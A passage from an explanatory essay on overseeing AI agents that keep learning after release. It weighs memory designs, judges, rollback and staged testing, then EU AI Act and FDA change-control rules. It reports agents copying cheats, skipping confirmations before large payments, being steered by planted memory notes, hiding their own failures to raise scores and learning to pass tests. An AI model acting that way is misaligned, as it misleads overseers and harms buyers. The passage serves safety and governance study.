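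The 2026 essay also expects that an agent that remembers its past actions could justify its decisions better, as long as it is honest.

The remaining hope is that training can give a model a character firm enough to resist bad incentives and misleading memories. The 2026 essay is cautiously optimistic, and some results are encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored every misleading history, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and Claude Fable 5 rarely skipped a confirmation. But no study has shown that character training caused these results, and a model that is firm in one respect may not be in another. Fable 5, for example, criticized sound arguments. Firmness also doesn't reliably carry over from one version to the next. Despite Sonnet 4.5's perfect record with misleading histories, Sonnet 4.6 skipped confirmation more often than any other Claude model in the memory-trap experiments.

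## Rules and designs that limit what follow-up may change

A company can't count on a model's character to stay firm from one version to the next, but it can limit what experience can change. The options range from keeping a log that has no effect on the agent to letting every result alter the model's weights. The table shows how supplier A's late deliveries would be handled under five of them, starting with the one that changes least.

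| Option | After five late deliveries | Can people read the change? | What limits the change? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | The record shows 50% on time, and the agent's advice stays the same | The agent doesn't change | – | – |
| Flag to a person | The purchasing manager gets an alert and decides what to do | The agent doesn't change | – | – |
| Lessons that a person approves | The agent drafts a rule about checking delivery records, and the manager accepts or rejects it | Yes | The manager, and the size of the memory | Yes, by deleting the rule |
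| Lessons stored automatically | The agent saves the rule and uses it for the next buyer | Yes, if anyone looks | The size of the memory | Yes, once somebody finds the rule |
| Continuous weight updates | Each late truck slightly changes the model | No | Nothing, unless the developer adds a limit | Only by restoring an older copy of the model |

If an agent only logs the outcomes of its recommendations, it stays exactly as its developers tested it, and buyers can still see how far to trust its forecasts. But the next buyer gets the same advice even if it has worked out badly, and the log is useful only if someone reads it. A flag alerts a person to the problem, but it may be a false alarm. Ordinary code should decide when to send the flag, because an agent scored on its record could improve its score by overlooking its own failures.

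Lessons that a manager approves keep the agent from repeating a mistake, but approval takes the manager's time and means the lessons reach the next buyer late. Storing lessons automatically removes the delay, but it also removes the manager's review, which might have caught a lesson based on a single storm. Anthropic's dreaming feature offers developers both settings. Limiting the memory's size doesn't prevent a short note from having a large effect. In the memory-trap experiments, a few sentences were enough to make an agent send a large payment without asking.

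A model can learn things from weight updates that are hard to put into a sentence, such as how to turn evidence into a probability. But as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. The group imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request, saying they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. When it later causes harm, investigators may not be able to tell whether the original training or the later learning was responsible.

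### Judges who didn't give the advice

The agent that recommended supplier A shouldn't be the only one to judge whether the recommendation was good. Suppose it drafts 200 lessons a month, 20 of them bad. A separate judge rejects 80% of the bad lessons and, by mistake, 10% of the good ones, so 4 bad lessons and 162 good ones enter the memory. Adding a second judge that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes would reduce these to about 1 bad lesson and 146 good ones. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, all 4 bad lessons still get through.

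The results of Asadolahi and colleagues suggest that the second case may be common when both judges are language models. A judge also needs access to the facts, which the judge in Kongsilp's customer-service test lacked.

Some agents in Vaid's experiments cheated after seeing other agents' cheats, even though those cheats had been rejected. The system should therefore store rejected lessons where only human investigators can read them.

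Human review takes more time. If a manager spends three minutes on each of the 166 lessons that pass the first judge, the work takes about eight hours a month. One purchasing department can manage this. A platform with 10,000 such customers would need about 83,000 hours a month, so it would have to leave the review to its customers or check only a sample.

The manager may also approve bad lessons because they look harmless, as some notes in the memory-trap experiments did. Showing the manager how a lesson changes the agent's recommendations would probably help. The company could run the agent on 50 stored cases with and without the lesson, then list the recommendations that changed. A mild-sounding lesson such as "be careful with late suppliers" would stand out if it reversed 30 of the 50 recommendations. This test takes 100 extra runs per lesson, and it works only if some of the cases differ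 from the one that produced the lesson. For example, a rule learned while deleting old files needs to be tested on a case that involves a payment.

### Taking a lesson back

Suppose the agent saves a bad lesson on March 10 and the manager discovers it on June 10. The simplest remedy is to restore the memory as it was on March 9, but this also discards three months of other lessons, most of them sound. If the memory records what each conclusion was based on (its provenance), the manager can remove the bad lesson and recheck only the conclusions that depended on it. In the supply-chain test, keeping those records cost more than it saved, so it makes the most sense where a missed error would be expensive.

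Changes to a model's weights can't be undone as precisely. A company that has kept an old copy of the model can go back to it and retrain without the bad data, but it pays for the training twice, and its users lose whatever the model had learned in the meantime.

Rolling back the agent doesn't take back the advice it gave between March and June. To find the affected buyers, the company needs to know which version of the memory the agent used for each recommendation. The log should record this along with the agent's version.

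An expiry date removes lessons that nobody has noticed are out of date, but it also removes sound ones. If 2% of lessons about suppliers go out of date each month, then after six months $0.98^6 \approx 0.89$ of them are still true. Deleting them all at that age would discard about eight sound lessons for every outdated one. It would also delete a lesson about a port that freezes each winter before the next winter came. It's better to have the agent recheck a lesson that has passed its date before relying on it, which takes a search but keeps the lessons that are still true.

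In Oberman's model, full resets remove an adviser's incentive to make people dependent on it, but they also erase the history that follow-up needs. A company can reduce this loss by keeping the recommendation log in its own database. Ordinary code can then score ten monthly deliveries even if the agent doesn't remember the buyer. The agent would still lose the buyer's preferences and have to ask for them again.

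### Test first, then release slowly

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes guidance for companies that build agents. Its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* recommends that changes be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". Runtime is when the agent is serving people. Under this guidance, a company collects feedback on each tool call, task and session, and regularly compares the agent's work with examples of correct behavior. If quality has declined, engineers write alternative instructions and test them away from users. They release the best version to a few users first and then to more.

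AWS objects to changing an agent at runtime because noisy feedback can make the agent worse and a bad automatic update can affect every copy in use. It concedes that runtime changes give faster feedback. It gives no measurements, but the two-tool experiment supports its claim about noisy feedback.

Slow changes, however, leave known errors in place. If supplier A has closed its nearby warehouse, an agent that waits a month for a tested release will give outdated advice for that month. Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer avoids such delays but still includes tests before each release, so the two companies disagree more about how long to test than about whether to test. Treating facts and habits differently also resolves part of the disagreement. The agent can save a new shipping address to memory immediately, with a link to the supplier's notice, but adopt a new rule for choosing suppliers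 only after tests.

Thorough tests require many runs. Suppose an agent makes a certain serious error in 1% of cases and an update doubles the rate. The company needs about 900 test cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That is manageable for one update a month. But if a million users each have an agent whose memory changes daily, testing every change would take 900 million runs a day. The company should also compare each new version with the original to catch a slow decline.

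Gradual release limits how many people a bad update can reach. If a company has 10,000 buyers and gives the new version to 1% of them, a serious fault affects 100 buyers. But the outcomes of advice arrive slowly. If the new version raises the share of late deliveries from 20% to 30%, the company needs about 120 deliveries to have a good chance of noticing, which takes two months if each of the 100 buyers orders monthly. Noticing a rise to 22% would take about 2,500 deliveries, or two years. A company that widens the release after a few days has checked for crashes and complaints but has little evidence about whether the advice got worse.

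AWS also recommends monitoring the feedback system itself. If the connection to the warehouse breaks, late deliveries stop appearing in the log, and a poorly written program could record that there were none that month.

### Testing where experience leads

Since nobody can retest a general-purpose agent after everything it learns, researchers have proposed studying how its behavior develops. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* recommends putting an agent through long simulated use before release. Evaluators would give it tasks, simulated users and feedback, and let it learn. At intervals they would switch learning off, measure the agent's abilities and tendencies, and switch learning back on. The pause matters because an agent that learns during testing may simply learn to pass the tests, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns.

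The results would show which kinds of behavior the agent can develop and how often. They would also help train a monitor to forecast how the behavior of an agent already in use will change, so that an evaluator could anticipate problems. The customer-service agent whose behavior suddenly collapsed shows why such tests have to be long.

Two problems could make such forecasts fail. The first is that small differences can grow, as they do in weather forecasting. If two copies of an agent have tendencies that differ by one percentage point, and every update increases the gap by half, they differ by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ points after ten updates. How one copy developed is then little help in predicting the other.

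The other problem is that an agent may settle into one of several stable patterns, depending on how it starts. A purchasing agent whose first orders from supplier A go well may keep choosing A and never learn that B is better. Another copy whose first orders from B go well may never try A. Evaluators who saw only the first pattern would have no evidence of the second. One example can prove that an agent has either problem, but no number of tests that fail to find one can rule either problem out.

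Developers could instead choose ways of learning that are easier to predict. One of the paper's suggestions is a contractive update rule, under which two copies that receive the same experience become more alike:

$$d\big(U(x,e),\,U(y,e)\big) \le c\,d(x,y), \qquad c < 1$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the states of the two copies, $e$ is the experience, $U$ is the update and $d$ measures how far apart the copies are. If $c$ is 0.5, a difference of 20 points shrinks to about 0.6 points after five updates. But the agent gradually loses the effects of its early experience, including lessons worth keeping.

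The paper also proposes gates that admit only some changes, and circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back when something looks wrong. A circuit-breaker might stop the agent from saving lessons after a burst of late deliveries. That would be wise if someone had tampered with the records, but harmful if a port strike had just begun and the agent needed to learn about it quickly.

All of this is still a research program, and no results so far show that forecasts of an agent's development work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal for drift bounds is at the same stage. It would require a new evaluation whenever an agent moved too far from the version that evaluators tested, so someone would first have to define "too far". Counting changed words wouldn't work, because one short note can have large effects. The group would prefer to monitor the mechanisms inside the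 model that produce safe behavior, which might reveal damage earlier than behavioral tests would, but the tools for following those mechanisms through continual learning don't exist yet.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. An agent that recommends suppliers of ordinary parts is probably outside this category. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A company that uses the system is called a deployer.

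The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring assistant that is biased against one group. Fewer people from that group get jobs, and if the company retrains the assistant on those decisions, the bias grows.

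This covers an agent that learns only from the applicants it has already favored. It doesn't obviously cover an agent that overreacts to bad luck or learns to ask needless questions, because neither fault has to involve biased output. If the article covers those faults at all, it would be under its broader requirements for accuracy and consistent performance.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform, for as long as the systems are in use. The data may come from deployers or elsewhere, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. But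 Article 72 concerns the system's performance, and doesn't require the provider to admit to a rejected applicant that the ranking was wrong.

The Act also has a way to approve learning in advance. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes from continued learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. For many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, the provider does the assessment itself.

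Most of this is not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

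Article 72 isn't among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It has little effect so far, because the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers must check their systems against are both postponed. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027. The European Union originally intended the template to be binding, but the amendment made it voluntary so that providers could adapt their plans.

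Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It's unclear whether years of learning would count as a design change. If not, a hiring agent launched in November 2027 could keep learning for a long time without having to meet Article 15.

### Approving changes before they happen

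American regulators have a more detailed scheme for medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan for AI software should contain, and the agency reissued the guidance in August 2025.

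In the plan, the manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, and sets the standard each change must meet. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA accepts plans for both automatic and manual updates. Test data should be separate from the training data and generally come from different sites, so that a model can't pass by memorizing one hospital's patients.

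If an update fails its test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, notes that any change outside the plan needs a new application. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorized plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can have it seized. Manufacturers should also tell users that the device may change and how it performs after each update.

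Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, manufacturers must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, before those changes. This prevents a series of unreviewed updates from gradually shifting the standard.

A company could write a similar plan for its own purchasing agent, although the FDA doesn't regulate such agents. The plan might let the agent use the receiving records to revise suppliers' on-time rates by at most ten percentage points a month, after testing each revision on stored orders. People would still define "late" and choose which records to use. The agent could then learn about suppliers without being able to change how its advice is scored.

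A plan like this leaves out any change that nobody anticipated. This matters little for software that reads one kind of scan, but a lot for an assistant that people ask about anything, because much of the value of experience lies in what it reveals unexpectedly. The FDA is still working out how to regulate such systems. In August 2026, it asked for comments on medical devices based on generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The approach may spread to other countries, because an international forum of medical-device regulators has finalized principles for adopting such plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

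### Whether the duty belongs to the company

Under both bodies of law, a company has the duty to follow up. The agent may do some of the work, but the provider or manufacturer must collect the evidence, decide what it means and take responsibility for the result.

There are good reasons for this. Authorities can fine a company or order it to withdraw a product, but these penalties would have little effect on an agent. A company also outlasts its models, so someone is still responsible if a newer model has replaced the one that gave the advice by the time the tenth delivery arrives. It can pool results from thousands of buyers and tell a bad rule from bad luck far sooner than it could from one buyer's ten orders. It can also assign people who didn't give the advice to judge it.

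But a provider that sells purchasing agents has as much incentive to record a high success rate as an agent trained on that rate, and it can choose a lenient definition of "late" just as easily. The EU's rules only partly reduce this danger, since providers assess many of their own systems. The provider also has less direct knowledge of outcomes, because the warehouse belongs to the buyer, who may not want to share its records. And the average across all buyers can be excellent even when one buyer's assembly line is idle.

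The agent is better placed to notice that a particular buyer is about to order again on outdated advice. It could detect the problem and draft the warning under rules the provider has set and tested. The buyer would keep the delivery records used to judge whether the advice was good. If the agent missed the problem, the provider would still be responsible. Neither the AI Act's monitoring rule nor the FDA's scheme creates that responsibility for ordinary advice about suppliers, so for now a buyer who wants it has to put it in the contract.
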